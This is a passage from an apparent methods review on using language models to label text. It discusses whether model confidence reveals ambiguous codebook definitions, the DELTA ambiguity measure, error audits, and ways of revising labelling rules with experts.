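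Coders can also agree more by following a simple rule that misses the concept, but that seems not to have happened here. Under the revised codebook, the coders disagreed with the labels from the original Cold War study about as often as they disagreed with one another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gaps in the codebook had caused much of the disagreement. But it covered only one task, and it measured agreement between labels, not whether any individual model had been unsure of its answers under the old codebook.

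### From many models to one

Two models can give opposite labels while each is certain, so a single model's confidence may not show that models disagree. Disagreement between systems also appears in work on AI "constitutions", lists of written principles that Clifford and colleagues (2026) reconstructed from data on which answers someone preferred. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clifford and colleagues found that different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

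If there are two possible verdicts, this figure could arise in at least two ways. On each item, all executors might give the same verdict a probability of 0.84 and draw their answers at random with those odds, so that two executors agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Any one executor's confidence would then show the uncertainty. Alternatively, every executor might be completely certain, but any two might apply the principles differently on 27% of the items. Their confidence would then show no uncertainty, even though the wording is just as open to interpretation.

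*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a test that helps to tell these situations apart. Seven open models labelled every text ten times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed at least once:

| Model | Coders agreed | Coders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
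| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference is statistically significant only for the first three models. The other models' confidence was close to 1, even on texts that people found hard. A label with a confidence of 0.95 will change at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time. Gemma 3 27B's labels changed on only 2% of the texts that the coders disagreed on, so its confidence can have been 0.95 or lower on at most about 5% of those texts. A researcher looking for unclear rules among this model's low-confidence labels would have had almost no labels to examine.

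The researchers also tested 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or leaving out six parts, such as the definition of the topic and the classification rules. For every model except Mistral 7B, six of the seven, the labels varied more between prompts on texts that divided the coders. Among the tasks with higher agreement, the average disagreement between prompts rose from 0.058 on texts the coders agreed on to 0.157 on texts that divided them for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.053 to 0.161 for Qwen2.5-7B. These two models' repeated answers to the same prompt had not shown this pattern.

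This is what one would expect if different prompts lead the model to settle on different readings, with near-certainty each time.

Labels can also change for reasons unrelated to meaning. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labeling what one political actor did to another in news reports. Reversing the order of the 15 entries in a detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on 312 texts, even though the definitions stayed the same. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. With a shorter codebook, reversing the order changed 25.5% of the labels, so the detailed codebook's additional rules may have made the labels slightly more stable.

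Anyone who compares prompts to find gaps in a definition therefore needs a baseline. If 21% of labels change when only the order changes, a similar rate after rewording a rule is no evidence that the old rule was unclear.

The cross-model results make it likely that unclear rules affect model labels, but whether such rules also lower a single model's confidence depends on the model. Four of the seven models tested showed no clear sign of a drop. The test also left out the six commercial models, which many researchers use.

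### Confidence with a missing or wrong definition

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, came closer to the ideal test by changing the definition and recording each model's confidence, though only as a number in the text it generated. They used nine models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, and five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive messages from places such as Twitter, online games and news sites. Each model labelled 1,000 texts per dataset. Some prompts gave only the name of the label, and others added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples or both. Six other prompts used a definition that didn't belong to the dataset, such as a definition of hate speech for a dataset about abuse in games.

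The table shows results for some of these prompts, averaged over models and datasets. "Labels changed" is the share of labels that differed from those the models assigned when given only the name.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label name only | 80.3% | – | 87.0% |
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
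| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 23.1% | 88.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | 9.2% | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | 13.3% | 88.5% |

The borrowed definitions changed the models' labels but left their confidence about the same. With the two hate speech definitions, which are narrow because they require an attack on a group, the share of positive labels was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With the two broadest definitions, it was 9 to 13 points too high. The Twitter definition changed almost a quarter of the labels and reduced accuracy, but average confidence was 88.1%, the same as with the right definition.

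A borrowed definition is wrong for the dataset, but it may still be clear, and applying a clear rule should not make a model less confident. Casanova and colleagues accept this and describe stated confidence as certainty given the instructions. The result means that researchers can't use confidence to detect that they have the wrong codebook, but it is weaker evidence about whether confidence can reveal gaps in a codebook.

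The first two rows are more informative about gaps in the definition, because a prompt with only the word "toxic" leaves nearly everything open. Adding the dataset's definition raised average confidence by 1.1 percentage points. That small average rise could reflect a larger effect on a few texts. The definition changed 11.3% of the labels, and a rise of ten points on those texts alone would produce the whole difference. The mixture account predicts such a local effect, so testing it would require a separate comparison of the texts where the definition matters. High mean confidence does not show that a definition is complete, since the models averaged 87% without one.

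Casanova and colleagues also tested whether better instructions corrected the errors a model made when the prompt gave only the label name. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt optimisation corrected 34.8% of these errors. They corrected 51.8% of errors with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, and 20.8% of those above 0.9. Adding examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider corrected only 8.5% of the high-confidence errors.

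With two labels, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so the figures don't establish that an unclear definition caused the less confident errors and that the instructions resolved them. The figures measure how easily labels change, and a label near the boundary changes easily whether or not the new information is relevant. The same instructions also turned some correct labels into wrong ones. Mistral-Small-24B, whose errors were the easiest to correct, also lost the most correct labels when given a wrong definition.

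The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and their training data will have covered the concept of toxicity in many forms. Results might differ for a more specialised concept or a newer model.

### Label names and built-in concepts

A model's confidence can't reflect a gap in the definition if the definition has little influence on its answer. Casanova and colleagues found signs of this. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a message toxic, hateful or offensive, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models labelled a dataset more accurately when their explanation was closer to its definition (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 model-dataset pairs, after removing differences in difficulty between datasets). The correlation remained positive when the prompt contained the definition, so the concept a model had acquired in training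 seemed to matter even then. A correlation can't prove this, but three measures of whether the model had memorised the texts had no such link with accuracy.

Halterman and Keith (2025) report more direct tests in *Codebook LLMs*. They point out that two well-known datasets define "protest" differently, and only one includes labour strikes. A model that relies on the word alone will label a strike the same way, with the same confidence, under both codebooks.

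Most of Halterman and Keith's tests used a codebook with 12 types of political violence in Pakistan. Under one of its rules, a clash between a crowd and the police is usually a violent political demonstration, not a riot, which few people would guess from the names. In one test, they added an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. To pass, a model had to reject the category when both the rule and the sentence were present, and keep it in the other three combinations. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B performed poorly. Both could find the right label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook, so they failed to apply the rule rather than to locate it.

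They also removed parts of the codebook to see which ones mattered. Mistral 7B had an F1 score of 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the names of the labels, and 0.20 with the names and one-sentence definitions but no clarifications or examples. In the replication of 14 studies, explicit classification rules raised agreement with the coders by about 3 percentage points across the 64 prompts, while a definition of the topic added only about 0.6. In both studies, rules about particular kinds of text seem to have helped more than a general description of the concept.

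A study by He and colleagues found a clearer benefit from definitions. The labels in its codebook depend heavily on whether an action has happened yet. A threat to begin a hunger strike counts as "threaten", the strike itself as "protest", and ending it after negotiations as "yield". The average F1 score over 1,033 texts was 0.457 with label names, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. When the researchers replaced the names with codes such as LABEL_1, the models still scored 0.566 with the short definitions, but only 0.152 with labelled examples and no definitions. The codes carry no meaning, so the models must have been using the definitions.

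Scores fell when a label's familiar name contradicted its definition. He et al. reassigned the names so that, for instance, the definition of a protest carried the name "mobilize". With the detailed codebook, the score against the new labels was only 0.081. Halterman and Keith also saw scores fall when they swapped names. He et al. caution that their own prompts still contained some of the original names, which gave the models conflicting instructions, so the result can't show how much of the failure came from the names' familiar meanings.

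None of these tests of names and rules measured confidence, and the models were small. Larger models may follow unusual rules much better. For small models, though, the results suggest a second explanation for high confidence, which is that the label's name may have a familiar meaning. In that case, neither a gap in the codebook nor fixing it would change the confidence score much.

### Measuring ambiguity through cases

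A researcher can apply a rule to many cases and measure how the answers diverge, instead of looking for doubt in one annotator's answers. Dong and colleagues developed such a measure, called DELTA, for laws, policies and other texts that prescribe what people may do. It can also be used for a labelling rule, where the cases are texts and the question is whether each text belongs under the label, not whether an action is permitted.

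Each rater answers two questions about every case, namely whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. The two answers should be opposites, but they sometimes aren't. Suppose that a school bans AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. A rater might say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this. The rater's judgement *x* is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if the two answers conflict. With $\bar{x}$ as the average over all raters, the score for one case is

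$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

The score is 0 if all raters clearly agree and 1 if the average is 0.5. A policy's DELTA score is the average over all cases. Each case's score divides exactly into a part within the ℓ raters and a part between them:

$$d = \underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_k x_k(1 - x_k)}_{\text{within raters}} + \underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{between raters}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the raters' judgements. Some invented examples with ten raters show how the parts behave:

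| Judgements | Score | Within raters | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four at 1, four at 0.5, two at 0 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A single model's confidence resembles the within-rater part. In the first row, every rater has a settled view, so questioning one rater, however thoroughly, wouldn't reveal that people disagree about the policy. Comparing answers across models can reveal this kind of ambiguity. It would also pick up some of the second kind, because models with low confidence will often give different answers by chance.

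Hiring people to judge every case is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version with simulated raters. GPT-5 wrote short descriptions of people with a stake in the policy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded each description and answered as that person. The researchers compared the results with human judgements of how 20 university speech policies, some deliberately vague and some precise, applied to 20 real controversies. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, which is moderate and based on 20 policies from one field. The human scores may also reflect more than unclear wording, since people who dislike a speaker may read the same rule more strictly.

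A simpler method is to show a model the policy and ask how ambiguous it is on a scale from 1 to 7. On the university policies, these ratings correlated only weakly with the human scores. Asking the model to imagine situations in which people might disagree didn't produce a strong correlation either.

Dong and colleagues then built a harder test based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. It included ten policies that should lead the simulated raters to agree on all cases and ten that should divide them. The simulated DELTA scores separated the two groups perfectly, while both kinds of direct rating ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. The wording of a labelling rule could mislead in the same way. "Label a comment offensive if it violates basic decency" sounds firm but would divide annotators, whereas a clumsily worded rule that lists the forbidden words might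 not.

The reversal shows that direct ratings can fail badly, but it doesn't show that they usually do, because Dong and colleagues built the set to expose this weakness. They acknowledge that someone could build another set to defeat their own method. They also report a more favourable result for direct ratings from Hall and Paschal (2026), who used a detailed checklist to have a model score the clarity of contracts in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The scores predicted which contracts would later be disputed, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75. Asking about specific weaknesses may work better than asking for a general impression, but someone has to write the checklist for each field.

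DELTA scores depend on the cases and raters, so they have no absolute meaning. They can show that annotators disagree less under one draft of a codebook than under another on the same texts. A low score on easy texts would not show that the codebook is clear.

### Why the signal is asymmetric

The repeated runs of GPT-OSS-20B show roughly how much a researcher can infer from whether one model's label changes. The three coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts in the 14 tasks, or 28%. If the model's average rates apply to all the texts together, its label changed on about 160 of those 395 texts and about 113 of the other 1,005. The coders therefore disagreed on 59% of the texts with a changing label and 21% of the texts with a stable one, which is not much below the overall 28%. GPT-OSS-20B also had the largest difference between the two groups of the seven models. For Gemma 3 27B, the chance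 that the coders disagreed is still 28% after ten identical answers, so a researcher learns almost nothing from its consistency.

A stable, confident label is only weak evidence that the definition is clear. The model may instead have settled on one of several readings or followed the familiar meaning of the label's name. People are more likely to reveal an unclear definition. Halterman and Keith observe in *What is a protest anyway?* that human annotators would ask what counts as a protest, whereas a model can use the category without pointing out that it is undefined.

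Low confidence can have causes other than an unclear definition, but it is a reason to read the affected texts and check whether the definition makes their labels clear. The check is still worthwhile when confidence is high.

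## Finding the cause of low confidence and repairing the definition

Each cause of low confidence needs a different remedy. Adding a rule can close a gap in the definition, but it won't help when a sentence lacks context, and a model that already applies a long codebook poorly may do worse with a longer one. A researcher can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and checking how the label probabilities shift. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, which need no reference labels.

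### Grouping the uncertain texts

The researcher can record the two most probable labels for every text with a confidence below, say, 0.7, and count how often each pair occurs. If most of these texts share the same pair, the rule that separates those two labels is the first thing to check. If one label appears in many different pairs, its definition may be too loose, which is a common problem with catch-all labels such as "other". Low confidence spread evenly across all pairs suggests a more general cause, such as a weak model or a confusing prompt.

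Common labels appear in more pairs simply because they are common, so it helps to divide each pair's count by the number of texts that received either label. The adjusted counts show where the uncertainty is, but not its cause. Texts may collect at a boundary because the rule is vague or because the texts themselves are ambiguous.

Each group should also include some texts that the model labelled with high confidence, from both sides of the boundary. A model can be almost certain about texts that divide people, as Gemma 3 27B was in repeated runs. If two nearly identical texts have opposite high-confidence labels, the boundary needs checking even though the soft labels don't indicate a problem.

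### Changing the names, the model and the context

Suppose a prompt defines a subjective sentence as one that expresses an opinion, and the model is unsure about four sentences. The table gives invented probabilities that the model labels each sentence "subjective" after one change at a time. The last two columns show the results of adding a rule that any reported opinion counts, or a rule that only the writer's own opinion counts.

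| Sentence | Original prompt | Neutral codes | Stronger model | Paragraph added | Any opinion | Writer's only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court applied the subjective test of intent | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| The new timetable is a dog's breakfast | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| The plan is radical | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The minister called it reckless | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

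For the second column, the researcher replaces the label names with codes such as L1 and L2 but keeps the definitions. The first sentence uses "subjective" as a legal term, which may have made the model more likely to assign the label with the same name. A large change suggests that the model relied on the name's familiar meaning. It could also mean that some of the name's probability had been going to its synonyms, which codes don't have. Models may favour one code over another, so the researcher repeats the test with the codes swapped. If replacing the names changes nothing, the definition may still have a gap.

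Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, ran this test with Llama 3.3 70B on the codebook of political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith had used. Hiding the label names lowered the F1 score for "other" from 0.404 to 0.235, so the name had been helping. It raised the score for "riot" from 0.667 to 0.804, probably because the everyday meaning of "riot" conflicted with the codebook's narrower one.

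Labelling the same text with a stronger model can reveal that the first model lacked knowledge. "A dog's breakfast" is a British idiom for a mess, and a model that knows it will recognise an opinion. But the stronger model is also confident about the minister sentence, where it may have settled on one reading, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that the definition was clear. If the stronger model is just as unsure, lack of ability becomes a less likely cause, though both models may have the same weakness.

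The surrounding paragraph can make clear how to label "The plan is radical", for instance if the writer goes on to call the plan a disaster. If adding it helps, the researcher should supply context for every text. However, the model may have started to label the paragraph instead of the sentence. To test for this, the researcher can instead add a paragraph of similar tone from an unrelated article, which should have little effect if the model is still labeling the sentence. If the original paragraph makes no difference, the missing information may be elsewhere, such as in the message that a comment replies to.

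### Supplying the rival readings

The last two columns test the definition most directly. For the minister sentence, the model becomes confident in opposite labels under the two rules, and missing context or a lack of knowledge would not easily explain that reversal. The results for the other sentences hardly change, because both rules give them the same labels.

This result shows that the label depends on the reading, but not which reading is correct or whether the original definition allows both. A model that follows instructions would also change its answer if the prompt said that every sentence about a minister is subjective. A person has to judge whether the definition allows each reading.

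If neither rule has an effect, the model may be ignoring both. The researcher can check this by including a few sentences whose labels the rules determine beyond doubt. If both rules raise confidence in the same label, the original prompt may have been too short, or the researcher may have picked readings that give this text the same label.

Researchers can also use the test to find out which reading a model has adopted by default when it is confident from the start. Luxi He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five open models whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each model judged every reply three times, once with an instruction to read the rule broadly, once with an instruction to read it narrowly, and once with neither. Where the broad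 and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, the third verdict showed which reading the model used by default. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most read a few rules narrowly, including one against harm to non-Western cultural traditions.

Published guidelines are a good source of candidate readings. For example, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that guidelines must specify whether annotators should look for explicit evaluation, implicit evaluation or both. It also recommends that annotators mark the expression that led to each label. This can help separate the readings, since two people who both answer "subjective" may have different words in mind.

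### Reading a handful of texts

Someone still has to read the texts to find the cause of an error, and readers can find it hard to agree. Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, examined errors by Muse, a tool that RAND built on language models to help researchers label interviews and other texts. Two experienced researchers independently assigned causes to about 150 errors from a written list of five. At first their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11. It reached 0.91 after several meetings, but because the researchers had discussed the errors, this second figure doesn't show how well two new readers would agree.

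One error often had several causes. On posts from forums about dieting and eating disorders, the reviewers blamed an unclear label definition for 80% of the labels that Muse wrongly applied and 71% of those it missed. For example, the codebook defined "thinspiration" as a drive for thinness and "weight loss" only as "body weight loss", which caused confusion between the two. The reviewers also found that the human labeling didn't follow the definition for 66% of the wrongly applied labels and 74% of the missed ones. Reviewers who can record only one cause per text will miss such combinations.

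Matveyenko and colleagues also gave some of the errors back to Muse as labelled examples. After six rounds, with 28 examples per label, kappa had risen by 0.09 on average. Labels with vague definitions gained the most. Kappa did not improve for labels that needed more context than the text provided, or that depended on unstated rules such as a limit of one label per text. Whether examples help is therefore another clue to the cause, although they can help for reasons unrelated to the definition.

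### An audit that begins with errors

Tai and Li developed a more formal procedure for telling these causes apart. It starts with errors against reference labels rather than low confidence, so it can detect confident mistakes that a search through uncertain texts would miss, but someone must first label a sample.

The researcher first looks for labels with an unusually low F1 score, or with a large gap between precision and recall. A table of reference labels against model labels then shows which categories the model confuses. For each major pattern of errors, a reviewer reads five texts, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear, and compares them with the codebook:

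| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Improve the model or prompt |
| The rule supports the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels | Reference-label issue | Re-examine the reference labels |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but a clarification within the existing definition would fix it | Codebook defect | Revise the rule |
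| A decision would require a criterion that the existing definition doesn't contain | Unsettled substantive question | Ask an expert in the subject |

Tai and Li revise a rule only if the same defect appears in most of the texts reviewed. They then test the revision on texts not used to diagnose the defect.

In the Pakistan codebook, Llama 3.3 70B did worst on "other". Of the texts with that reference label, it labeled only 42% correctly and labeled another 30% "assassination". The codebook used "other" for incidents that were "not easily categorized", which gave the model little reason to choose it over a more specific label. "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a later clarification extended it to any body found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence. A report of an unexplained death could therefore fit both categories.

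The first revision gave "other" two conditions. Either the report says too little about the attacker and the target to support a specific category, or the event falls outside all of them, as when an old shell explodes. The second revision limited "assassination" to reports showing that someone had singled out the victim, and sent unexplained deaths to "other". On 1,045 new texts, the F1 scores were:

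| Category | Original | "Other" revised | Both revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot (not revised) | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The gain for "other" was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.185, but the gain for "assassination" was not. Average performance hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the improvement.

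A better model would not necessarily have fixed the problem. Halterman and Keith had trained a version of Mistral 7B on labelled examples. On the 573 texts used for diagnosis, it had a higher overall F1 score than Llama with the revised codebook (0.784 against 0.748, weighted by category size), but it scored only 0.232 on "other", against 0.569 for Llama.

The audit also identified a category that needed no revision. Llama found only 46% of the government attacks on civilians, but the reference labels for these texts were inconsistent. Annotators had labelled one report of security forces destroying militants' hideouts as an attack on civilians and another as an attack on armed groups. A new rule might have raised the score by teaching the model to reproduce these inconsistencies.

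Removing the definition from the prompt can expose other doubtful reference labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), language models classified descriptions of laboratory tests. Without the definitions, some of their answers changed to match the reference labels. The paper suggests that the people who assigned those labels may also have guessed what the categories meant. All the models had low confidence on one test that an expert had marked "cannot define", but a single case is little evidence of how reliable that signal is.

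The second codebook that Tai and Li audited classifies politicians' statements about European Council summits as claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or "descriptive". After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The published codebook probably left out some of the rules the original coders used.

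Here the definition contradicted itself. Under one passage, statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something were descriptive, while another passage allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. The revision made the label depend on whether the statement credits a specific actor. Llama's F1 score for the "sharing credit" label on new texts rose from 0.589 to 0.653.

However, a revision that improves one model's labels can worsen another's. When Tai and Li repeated the audit with Gemma 4 31B, they arrived at a different rule, which counts a statement crediting both the speaker's country and the European Union as sharing credit. The rule raised Gemma's score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, and Llama's average over the four categories fell by 0.035. Researchers should therefore test a revision on the model that will do the labelling.

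That rule also shows that a codebook defect can be hard to distinguish from an unsettled question. The original codebook covered credit for one's own government and credit for others, but not both at once. Tai and Li treated the missing case as something to clarify. One could equally say that they chose a new boundary for the concept, a decision their procedure reserves for subject experts.

To plan the test of a revision, Tai and Li work out how many corrected errors it would take to detect an improvement. If a revision corrects *d* of the *n* texts in a category and introduces no new errors, the improvement is *d*/*n*, and its standard error is about √*d*/*n*. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual significance level, the improvement must be about 2.8 standard errors:

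$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d}/n} = \sqrt{d} \geq 2.8, \quad \text{so} \quad d \geq 7.8$$

About eight corrections are therefore enough. If the error affects 8% of the texts in a category, the test needs about 100 texts from that category, or more if the revision also introduces errors.

### Asking experts about disputed cases

Early in a project, there may be too few reference labels for an audit, and one model's confidence may vary too little to identify difficult texts. Disagreement between models can then help choose which texts experts should see.

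*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (Zeyu He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of online mathematics lessons. Two education researchers had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do. Six models from different companies labeled 6,595 utterances using the earliest version of that codebook. The study measured disagreement on each utterance as the entropy of the six votes, divided by $\log_2 6$ so that it ranges from 0 to 1. An even split between two labels scores 0.39 and six different labels score 1, regardless of how confident each model is.

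The study then compared several ways of turning disputed cases into a better codebook, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions. In one, the model revised the codebook alone. In the others, the two experts edited the model's proposed changes, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled 60 disputed utterances each and gave reasons. The same six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled earlier:

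| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% | – |
| Experts edited the model's changes | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed cases with reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | – |

The ranges cover different versions of the same approach. The model gained nothing on its own, probably because disagreement can reveal a disputed boundary without showing where the experts want it. The experts' labels and reasons supplied that information. The F1 score rose most for the ten labels with the most disagreement, from 0.295 to 0.568.

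Part of the gap between the approaches comes from how many codebook entries each one revised. Labelling disputed cases led to revisions of 24 entries, while most versions of the question method revised only 12. The version that revised up to 25 reached 60.5%, so a fairer estimate of labelling's advantage over answering questions is about four percentage points.

The comparison with the experts' own codebook needs more care, because the experts wrote theirs for people, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its version for language models. The experts had also worked on the project for six months, about 300 hours each by their own estimates, before they spent three hours labelling the disputed cases. The study therefore doesn't show that experts new to a task could achieve the same result so quickly. Zeyu He and colleagues compared the codebooks by accuracy, so we don't know whether the best one made any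 single model more confident.

Using disagreement to improve instructions is older than language models. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) notes that guidelines for crowd workers rarely cover every case. Revolt, a system from 2017, used disagreement among workers to find unclear concepts and sharpen their definitions. Two systems from 2018 used workers' reports instead. Sprout collected workers' questions about a task, and WingIt sent the ambiguities they noticed to the person who set the task.

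*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) had workers look for difficult cases before labelling began. Given a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", they searched the web for pictures for which the instructions gave no clear answer, such as one of a toy dog, and named the type of ambiguity. The workers found the assignment hard to understand until the researchers included an example. This approach can find gaps in the instructions that no case in a sample of the data would expose, whereas disagreement can only reveal gaps that affect cases already labelled.

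### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

If the goal is only to reduce disagreement, a program can search for better wording by itself. Luxi He and colleagues did this for five of the rules they had adapted from Claude's constitution. One model judged whether replies complied with a rule, following 12 interpretive strategies in turn, most of them taken from principles that courts use to interpret laws. A second model proposed ten new wordings, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy over the 12 verdicts. It repeated this until the gains were small. The researchers also trained a model to write revisions, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original text.

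The entropy here measures how much the verdict depends on the interpretation, so it resembles the between-readings part of a single model's uncertainty. On 5,000 new conversations, the original rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413 bits, about the same as an 11-to-1 split among the 12 verdicts. The best revision, to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm, lowered this to 0.033. The entropy of the other four rules also fell, to between 0.016 and 0.096.

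However, some revisions changed a rule's meaning. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while its revision only required them not to "promote or condone" these things. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule, since it doesn't oppose any of them, but clearly satisfies the revision. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, perhaps because the new rule requires less. (One passage in the paper reverses the two wordings, but the requirement changes either way.) Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Luxi He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

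Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) used rewording to find unclear passages in policies for online content. They wrote a policy, had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning, and labelled the same texts under both versions. People then read only the texts whose labels differed and clarified the policy. The process ended when the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

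This saves a lot of reading, but it can miss an ambiguity if the labelling model interprets both versions the same way. The paraphrases that Chen, Liu and colleagues criticised have the same limitation.

Chakrabarti and colleagues needed clear policies to train CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that decides whether a text violates a written policy. They trained it on policies that contradict each other. For each type of harm, they wrote five policies ranging from permissive to strict, and for some types they added versions with small changes, such as removing one protected group. The same comment could therefore violate one policy but not another. A model that judged comments by a general sense of what is offensive would often be wrong, so CoPE had to learn to use the policy's text.

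On policies and texts that CoPE had not seen in training, its F1 score for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On Ethos, an outside dataset, both scored 84%. CoPE did worse on harassment, at 73%. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE. This kind of training should make the test with rival readings more informative, because the model is less likely to fall back on a label's familiar meaning. But Chakrabarti and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether CoPE's confidence falls when a policy has a gap. The training policies were as unambiguous as possible, so they did little to teach the model to be less confident when a policy is unclear.

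### When a clear rule measures the wrong thing

A rule can raise both confidence and agreement without capturing the intended concept. Suppose a codebook says that a sentence is subjective if and only if it contains quotation marks. Almost any model or person could apply this rule with near certainty. If annotators used it to assign the reference labels, the model would also be accurate and well calibrated. But the rule would label a quoted train time as subjective and miss every opinion that the writer states without quotation marks.

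Real revisions can fail in less obvious ways. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that a rule to code all unclear texts as "no" may increase agreement but reduce validity. If many of the unclear texts belong to a category, coders who apply the rule consistently will underestimate how common that category is.

Higher accuracy against reference labels does not show that a revised definition is correct either. Tai and Li interpret their own accuracy gains only as evidence that the new wording helps a model reproduce the existing labels. They suggest having people who were not involved in the revision apply both versions of the codebook. The revision of the Cold War codebook partly did this by testing both versions on crowd workers. Such a test shows whether other people can apply a rule consistently, but not whether the rule is correct.

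The right rule depends on the purpose of the labels. Halterman and Keith compared how four established codebooks define "protest". One requires at least three participants, another requires "a large number", and a third sets no minimum. They also differ on violence by protesters, so the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" counts as a protest under some definitions but not others. Each definition can be correct for its own project, but Halterman and Keith expect them to produce different measurements from the same texts.

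The choice can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a peaceful protest raises support for the opposition by 1 percentage point and a violent one lowers it by 9. A researcher wants to study peaceful protests but uses a codebook that doesn't mention violence, and 20% of the events labelled "protest" are violent. The average effect is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 percentage point, so protests appear to reduce support.

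Halterman and Keith tested a similar case in a simulation with 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels. They used a statistical method that corrects the model's errors using the expert labels. When the codebook excluded violent events, the corrected estimates were right on average. When it didn't mention violence, a more accurate model made the estimates more precise, but they were biased at any level of accuracy because the experts had followed the same incomplete codebook.

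They propose two standards for a complete codebook. Experts in the field should agree that it covers every aspect that matters for the study, and two experts working independently with only the codebook should agree on almost every label. The rule about quotation marks would easily meet the second standard but fail the first.

Before revising any rules, it also helps to write down the purpose of the labels and choose a few test cases whose labels follow from it. For the fact-checking project that Ruggeri and colleagues had in mind, a quoted insult has to count as objective. The researcher should reject any revision that changes that label, even if models and annotators then agree more.

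## Handling cases that stay uncertain

Some texts will fit more than one label even after a researcher has settled the purpose of the labels and revised the codebook. The best way to handle them depends on what the labels are for. A moderation team can pass a doubtful comment to a person, but a researcher estimating the prevalence of hate speech has to account for the doubtful comments in the estimate.

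### Setting a threshold for abstention

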